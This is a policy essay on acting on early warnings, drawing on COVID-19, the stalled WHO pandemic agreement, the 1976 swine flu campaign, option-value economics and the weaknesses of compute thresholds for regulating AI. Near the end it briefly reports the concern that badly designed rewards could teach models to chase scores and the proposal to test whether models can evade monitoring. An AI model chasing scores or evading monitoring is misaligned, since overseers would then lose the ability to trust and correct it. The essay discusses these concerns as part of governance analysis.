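When COVID-19 appeared, governments already had a monitoring system and a binding agreement. The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, required 196 states to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China picked up a public notice from Wuhan's health authorities about pneumonia cases of unknown cause. China supplied details on 3 January after the WHO asked for them. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, and Thailand reported the first case outside China two days later.

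China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The committee met again on 30 January, and the WHO's director-general declared an emergency that day, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases and no deaths outside China. This was a month after the first signal, which was late for a disease that spread so fast but early enough for most countries to prepare.

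Many governments did little with that time. Dozens restricted travel from China, against the WHO's advice, but fewer prepared to find and isolate cases at home. The United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China from 2 February. But its first official test kits were faulty, and most public laboratories could not test for the virus until the end of February. Italy discovered local outbreaks on 21 February and locked down the whole country in the second week of March. Britain locked down on 23 March, 53 days after the emergency declaration. An independent panel that reviewed the response for the WHO in 2021 called February 2020 a month of lost opportunity.

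South Korea made much better use of the same warning. On 27 January its officials asked companies to develop a test, and they authorised the first one on 4 February. They could act so quickly because an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, had killed 38 people there in 2015, and the country had then empowered regulators to approve tests in an emergency. Both countries received the WHO's warning on the same day, but South Korea had done more advance work than Britain, so its P in the condition R − P ≤ W was larger.

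The regulations did little to make governments act. States had a duty to report outbreaks, but an emergency declaration led only to non-binding recommendations. This supports attaching specific duties to an alarm in advance, as in the worked trigger clause for AI, though it does not prove that governments would obey them. The regulations also required every state to build a basic capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks by 2012, and most missed that deadline.

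### The unfinished pandemic agreement

According to the WHO, governments began work on a new pandemic treaty in 2022 and adopted it at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. They reached agreement partly by leaving the hardest question to a later annex, which is supposed to settle how countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and what they receive in return, such as vaccines and treatments.

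The annex was due at the assembly in May 2026, but negotiators missed that date and asked for up to another year. States cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow between January and March. Governments now hope to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

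More than 82 months have passed since the emergency declaration, and the agreement still binds nobody. The 60 months assumed for a rule in the power-grid example therefore look optimistic for a worldwide treaty on a divisive subject, even after a disaster that killed millions. Postponing a difficult question made adoption possible but saved no time overall, because states held up the rest of the text pending an answer.

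Better detection would do little to end this dispute, since all sides accept that pandemics are dangerous. Richer countries want anonymous access to genetic data. Poorer countries fear they would hand over data without any guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned in July that the next pandemic would not wait. But after the September round, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Ramakrishnan writes for an advocacy group that follows the talks on behalf of developing countries. The delegations' caution has some justification, since a bad deal could last for decades. Talks on AI could stall similarly if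 countries without frontier developers wanted access to models in return for accepting limits on chips.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

Governments that act on every alarm will sometimes cause harm with no benefit. In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19. It had appeared near the end of the flu season, as earlier strains did before returning as epidemics, and two theories about the timing of epidemics also suggested one was due. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

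The epidemic never came. The authorities suspended the campaign in December, after about 40 million of 200 million Americans had been vaccinated, because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. They had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The disease affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and Hansen and Tickner estimate that these cost the government about as much as the $100 million it had spent on the campaign.

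They do not think the decision was clearly wrong given what people knew at the time. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. On financial grounds alone, $135 million was a fair price for even a 4% chance of preventing a similar pandemic.

How officials carried out the decision is easier to criticise. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. By one account, the committee's leaders dismissed this during a break in the meeting because distribution would take too long. There was good precedent for their concern, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks began. But storage would have kept most of the benefit of acting early while avoiding most of the harm if the alarm was false.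 The choice depended on whether officials could distribute the vaccine faster than the virus would spread from a second outbreak, and they do not seem to have examined this carefully.

British researchers infected six volunteers with the new strain, and four developed only minor symptoms. American officials reportedly knew this but continued the campaign. Six volunteers are too few to settle how dangerous the strain was, but officials might have taken the result more seriously if they had agreed beforehand what evidence would end the campaign. For the same reason, a trigger for action on AI needs a rule for when to end that action.

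### How common false alarms are

Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of regulating a danger that did not exist. They accepted only four as false alarms, including swine flu. For a case to count, a government must have taken regulatory action, and later science must have shown with at least "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the suspected risk was absent.

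The other three were American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra corn because it expected a plant disease to return as severely as the year before. From 1977 saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had to carry a cancer warning because studies found that it caused tumours in rats, though the mechanism does not seem to apply to people. Regulators were also slow to accept radiation as a way to kill germs in food.

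Hansen and Tickner classify about a third of the 88 cases as real risks and another third as unresolved. In most of the rest, no government had introduced regulation, critics had looked at only part of the risk, or a measure against one risk had created another. They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of this review for labelling highly uncertain risks as "real". According to Cox, it sometimes treated a deliberately cautious regulatory assumption as a measured value, or a claimed statistical association as a proven cause. If Cox is right, the review undercounts false alarms.

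Four out of 88 is a misleading false-alarm rate, even on Hansen and Tickner's own figures. Only about 33 of the cases are settled as either real risks or false alarms, and four out of 33 is roughly one in eight. If all the unresolved cases were also false alarms, the share would be just over half. The true share could be almost anywhere between these, and it would cover only the cases that critics complained about. The review better supports the conclusion that many dangers people dismissed as scares were real, unless Cox's objection applies to most of them.

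The definition also leaves out false alarms that do damage without leading to regulation. In 1998, a small study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and larger studies found no link, but for several years fewer British parents vaccinated their children. An unfounded claim that an AI model can build a weapon could also do harm even if governments ignored it, perhaps by drawing would-be attackers to the model.

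### What better monitoring could cure

The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making* quotes the 2001 volume's preface, which attributes late action even more to "the absence of political will" than to a lack of trusted information. This explanation fits these cases fairly well, but "political will" is vague, and different reasons for its absence call for different remedies.

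| Cause of inaction | Example | Could better monitoring cure it? | What a prior rule could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed evidence | Asbestos before 1930 | Often, if the harm appears quickly | An agreed result that is enough for action |
| Interested parties | Asbestos after 1955 | Only if outsiders do the monitoring | Independent testers with a right of access |
| Nobody with a duty to act | COVID-19 in February 2020 | No | A named authority, a deadline and a required response |
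| Fear of crying wolf | BSE from 1987 to 1996 | Partly, by making alarms more accurate | A temporary response that starts by default |

Monitoring helps most when people sincerely disagree about the facts. A 1930 survey of British asbestos workers led to regulation after three decades of individual reports had failed to do so. For AI, better tests could settle whether a model helps a novice build a biological weapon. They would be less useful for a danger like BSE, whose effects on people stayed hidden for years. Loss of control over an AI system may be closer to that kind of danger.

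Collecting more evidence may achieve little when an interested party controls it. Turner Brothers commissioned a good study and then tried to bury it. Britain's agriculture ministry had no product to sell, but it had a similar conflict of interest because it also had a duty to support farming. The American centre that tests AI models belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, so the centre could face the same pressure over its warnings. Governments can reduce that risk by giving a separate body the right to publish the findings. They need to do this before an alarm, because an official who has just received an awkward result has a reason to oppose giving anyone that right.

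The case for making rules first is clearest when nobody has a duty to act on warnings. Australian officials at first overlooked OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, and more accurate information in the email would not have made anyone open it sooner. Designating a contact in each government, with a deadline for passing warnings on, would cost very little and would not require agreement on how dangerous AI is.

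The fear of raising a false alarm is harder to remove because it has some basis. Researchers have long believed that false alarms make people ignore later warnings, according to *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings. It recommends stating the uncertainty in every warning and explaining afterwards why an alarm was false. Southwood's committee did state its uncertainty, but ministers left it out when they spoke to the public. A rule that automatically imposes a short precaution takes some pressure off officials, because nobody has to stake their reputation on the danger being real.

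Rules set in advance still have to be enforced, and the asbestos rules led to only two prosecutions in 37 years. Gee and Greenberg would therefore make companies liable for harm early, so that ignoring a warning costs them money. Britain did this for nuclear accidents in 1965. Liability might make AI developers take their own test results more seriously, though it would do little about a catastrophe that no company could pay for. Financial interest also becomes a weaker safeguard if people forget the original warning. The insurance industry's caution of 1918 did not last, and by the early 1990s American pollution claims, many of them for asbestos, had brought Lloyd's of London close to collapse.

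## What it costs to act too early or too late

The swine flu campaign spent public money on an epidemic that never came, and many people died because Britain was slow to act on asbestos. A government facing a new danger doesn't know which of these mistakes it is about to make. If it waits, it may learn something useful, but it may also lose the chance to act. In the 1970s economists worked out how to put a value on keeping that chance.

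### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examine irreversible decisions. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who use the usual method of comparing average outcomes approve irreversible projects too often, even if they are indifferent to risk, because the method leaves out what people will learn later.

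*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument as a choice about a piece of land over two periods. A planner can preserve the land or develop it, and development is permanent. The planner learns what the land will be worth in the second period only just before that period starts.

Suppose that developed land will then be worth 60, while preserved land will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. Preserved land is worth 50 on average, so development looks better. But a planner who leaves the land alone can decide after learning the answer, and will preserve it if it is worth 100 and otherwise develop it for 60. That averages 80. The additional 20 is the option value:

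option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Here D and P are the second-period values of developing and preserving, and E is the average. The option value is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before. In the example, the planner should develop immediately only if that brings in more than 20 during the first period. Fisher concedes that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher, have used the simpler averages.

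The OECD points out that option value also requires a chance to learn. If the planner would know no more in the second period than in the first, the 20 disappears. Waiting for evidence about AI therefore makes sense only for dangers that researchers can learn about in the meantime. It gains little if the first visible sign of a danger is the damage it does.

### Permanent harms and permanent rules

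In the land example, building is the irreversible step, so option value favours caution. Publishing a model's weights is a similar step. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes precautions in such cases as a burden that regulators accept to keep their options open, and calls the approach "act, then learn". But Sunstein notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time can't be reversed. If a rule delays a medical AI system by two years, some patients will die before they can use it.

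In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2006) identifies two kinds of irreversibility that affect when to act. Lasting damage is a reason to act early, but sunk costs are a reason to wait, because a power company that has installed expensive filters cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Both effects grow with the amount of uncertainty and the speed at which people can resolve it, so uncertainty alone does not favour either acting early or waiting.

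Economists disagree about whether the sunk costs of acting or the irreversible damage from waiting usually matter more. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, counts political inflexibility as another drawback of acting, and reports that sunk costs and inflexibility often outweigh irreversible environmental damage. For climate change, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that irreversible damage usually matters more under realistic assumptions. It also offers a rule of thumb that waiting can be best when people learn fast and damage builds slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and a sudden collapse is possible.

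By that rule, different AI dangers need different treatment. Testers can learn about a model's hacking skills within weeks, and companies can repair much of the damage from most cyberattacks. But good test results reveal little about the risk of losing control of an AI system, and the damage might be permanent.

Some rules are also harder to change than others. The EU took eight months to postpone its duties for high-risk AI, which suggests that governments can loosen a domestic or regional law fairly quickly if industry wants them to. But states normally have to repeat most of the treaty-making process to amend a treaty. The fear of locking in a mistake is therefore much more reasonable for a detailed treaty than for a national reporting duty.

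### A worked comparison

An invented example shows the trade-off. An AI danger has a 10% probability of being real. If it is real, it will cause 1,000 units of harm. A rule against it costs 40 units and removes 80% of the harm, leaving 200.

A government that acts now loses 40 for certain and still faces a 10% chance of losing another 200, so its expected loss is 40 + 0.1 × 200 = 60.

A government that waits pays for the rule only if an alarm shows that the danger is real. Let q be the chance that the alarm comes and the rule then arrives in time, which requires R − P ≤ W. If both happen, the government pays 40 and loses 200. Otherwise it loses the full 1,000. The expected cost of waiting is

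0.1 × [240q + 1,000(1 − q)] = 100 − 76q.

Waiting is cheaper than acting now only if 100 − 76q is less than 60, which means that q must exceed about 0.53.

Suppose that q is 0.4 for an unprepared government, and that spending 10 on monitoring and on drafts prepared in advance raises it to 0.8. Monitoring gives more warning, and the drafts shorten the response. The prepared government's expected cost is 10 + 100 − 76 × 0.8 = 49.2.

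| Policy | Expected cost if the danger has a 10% probability | Expected cost if it has a 30% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never make a rule | 100 | 300 |
| Wait without preparing (q = 0.4) | 69.6 | 208.8 |
| Wait after preparing (q = 0.8) | 49.2 | 127.6 |
| Act now | 60 | 100 |

Prepared waiting costs least if the probability of catastrophe is 10%, but acting now costs least if it is 30%. The two cost the same at about 16%. Two people could therefore agree on everything else and still recommend opposite policies because one puts the probability at 10% and the other at 20%. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary by far more than that.

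The value of q also depends on the kind of rule the government is waiting to make. With six months of warning, 0.8 seems possible for an order under existing powers or for a trigger clause that states have already adopted. For a treaty that states have not begun to negotiate, q is close to zero, and waiting is almost as bad as never making a rule.

### How the result changes

The example assumes that harmless cases never set off an alarm. If they do, the waiting government will sometimes lose 40 unnecessarily. At a 10% probability of real danger, prepared waiting still has a lower expected loss than acting now, as long as fewer than 30% of harmless cases set off an alarm.

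The example also assumes that an early rule is permanent. Suppose instead that half of its cost falls in later years, and that the government repeals it if the danger turns out not to be real. The expected cost of acting early then drops from 60 to 42, which is less than the cost of prepared waiting. If repeal is uncertain, early action has the lower expected cost only when the government is at least 60% likely to repeal an unneeded rule. An expiry date or a scheduled review could therefore matter more than a small improvement in the rule itself.

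Early rules may also miss their target, which is the strongest numerical argument for detecting first. If the drafters misunderstand the danger and the early rule removes only half of the harm, acting now leads to a loss of 90. Even waiting without preparation then leads to a smaller loss, provided that the later rule still removes 80% of the harm.

Comparing expected losses has several limits. Nobody knows the probability of a new kind of catastrophe. A certain loss of 100 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000 have the same expected loss, but a society might recover from losing 100 and not from losing 1,000. A government might therefore reasonably accept a higher expected loss to avoid an outcome that nobody could repair. The people a rule burdens are also often different from those it protects. These calculations are more useful for showing which assumptions a recommendation depends on than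 for choosing a policy.

### Compute thresholds as a dated rule

Rules based on the amount of computation used to train a model are an example of AI governance that has already aged badly. When governments first wrote rules for frontier models, training compute was a convenient sign of a model's capability because officials could estimate it before anyone had tested the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

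Developers then found other ways to make models more capable. One is to let a model compute for longer when someone uses it, by having it reason in more steps or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that both the European and the American thresholds ignored this kind of computation. It suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10²⁴ in one that computes for longer during use. A threshold of 10²⁵ would then cover only the first model, even though both have the same ability.

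This method has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many techniques stop helping after a certain point, so a model as old as GPT-4 might gain little from 100,000 times as much computation during use. Developers can also adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. This typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

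Training has also become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, rather than the threefold that Scher and colleagues assumed. At the sixfold rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in about 15 months, compared with 25 months at the threefold rate.

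Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, according to the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less computation than its predecessor in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, many of them much less (IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Kaplan writes that some of those models had advanced the frontier (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

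According to the Carnegie Endowment, most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later training stages as well as pretraining. If California counts computation as Anthropic does, most of the Claude models of 2026 would be exempt from those requirements. That would be a serious gap in a law written for the largest AI developers.

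A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, when many of them will presumably be ordinary products. That April 2025 forecast may prove too high if other developers have reduced their use of computation as Anthropic has. Even so, the law can cover mediocre models that took a lot of computation while missing better ones that took less.

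Supporters of thresholds expected them to be only a rough measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators use them as a first filter to identify models for closer examination, update them, and combine them with other measures. Ansari still considers them useful as a first filter. But a mistake in the filter can cause serious harm if it lets a dangerous model escape examination.

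The advice to keep updating thresholds was harder to follow. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. In response to opponents, legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. California therefore adopted a threshold that was likely to become outdated and made it harder to correct. The EU was more careful, since the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law and can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk.

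Finding a better measure than a FLOP count is difficult. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures a model's errors in predicting text before developers train it further. Unlike a FLOP count, pretraining loss accounts for efficiency gains, but it misses what a model learns later. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

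Kaplan's reply compares three of OpenAI's models on pretraining loss and on a combined score for their abilities after all training:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. A limit on pretraining could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards. Kaplan worries that badly designed rewards could teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He would combine measures, including scores on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside companies.

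Rules could also cover how people use models. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting that use and found that big providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them. None was adequate against a capable state running its own model. These methods might help a regulator supervise a cooperative company, but a treaty between rivals would need stronger ones.

### Whether monitoring displaces rules

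In the worked example, monitoring helps later rules, but it could also replace them. Testing institutes and regulators compete for money and a small number of specialists. A minister who has just opened an institute may feel less pressure to pass a law. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

Britain has tested frontier models through a government institute since November 2023, but its rules for them were still emerging and non-statutory in September 2026, according to Ansari. This is consistent with the worry that testing can displace legislation. It does not show that the institute displaced a law, because the government might not have passed one anyway.

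Monitoring can be a net loss if nobody prepares to use the results. In the worked example, spending 10 on preparation is worthwhile only if it raises q by more than 0.13. If the government spends all of it on tests and none on drafts, q might rise only from 0.4 to 0.5. The expected cost would then be 72, slightly more than the 69.6 for doing nothing in advance.

Some calls for research are meant to delay rules, and tobacco is the best-documented case. In January 1954 American tobacco companies placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to support research into smoking and health, and set up a committee to fund it. The first warning labels appeared on American cigarette packets twelve years later. In 1969 an internal Brown & Williamson document described doubt as "our product". In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies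 had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

The tobacco companies paid for research too, so an AI developer's support for research is weak evidence that it will accept the results. That support would be more convincing if the developer said beforehand which finding would justify a rule. The proof against the tobacco companies came largely from internal documents, and outsiders rarely see such documents at AI companies.

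A weak monitoring law might also block a stronger one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, and quotes Governor Newsom saying it "does a little, not enough". An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them in response to opposition. The group's worry is reasonable, because a federal law that copied SB 53 and overrode state laws would prevent states from adding the audits later.

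*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a first step, meant to produce evidence for later policy. So far, the law has encouraged other states to legislate. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, though these could repeat its weaknesses. Singer and colleagues warn that California's early choices about which companies to cover and how to handle incident reports will shape the state's approach for years.

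There is some evidence that testing institutes can provide a base for binding rules. CAISI, the American testing centre, began with voluntary agreements, and a 2026 proposal would make its tests compulsory before a frontier model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under the proposal, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Compulsory testing needs a centre to carry it out, but if Congress left CAISI short of staff or tools, developers could wait for the deadline to pass and release their models untested.
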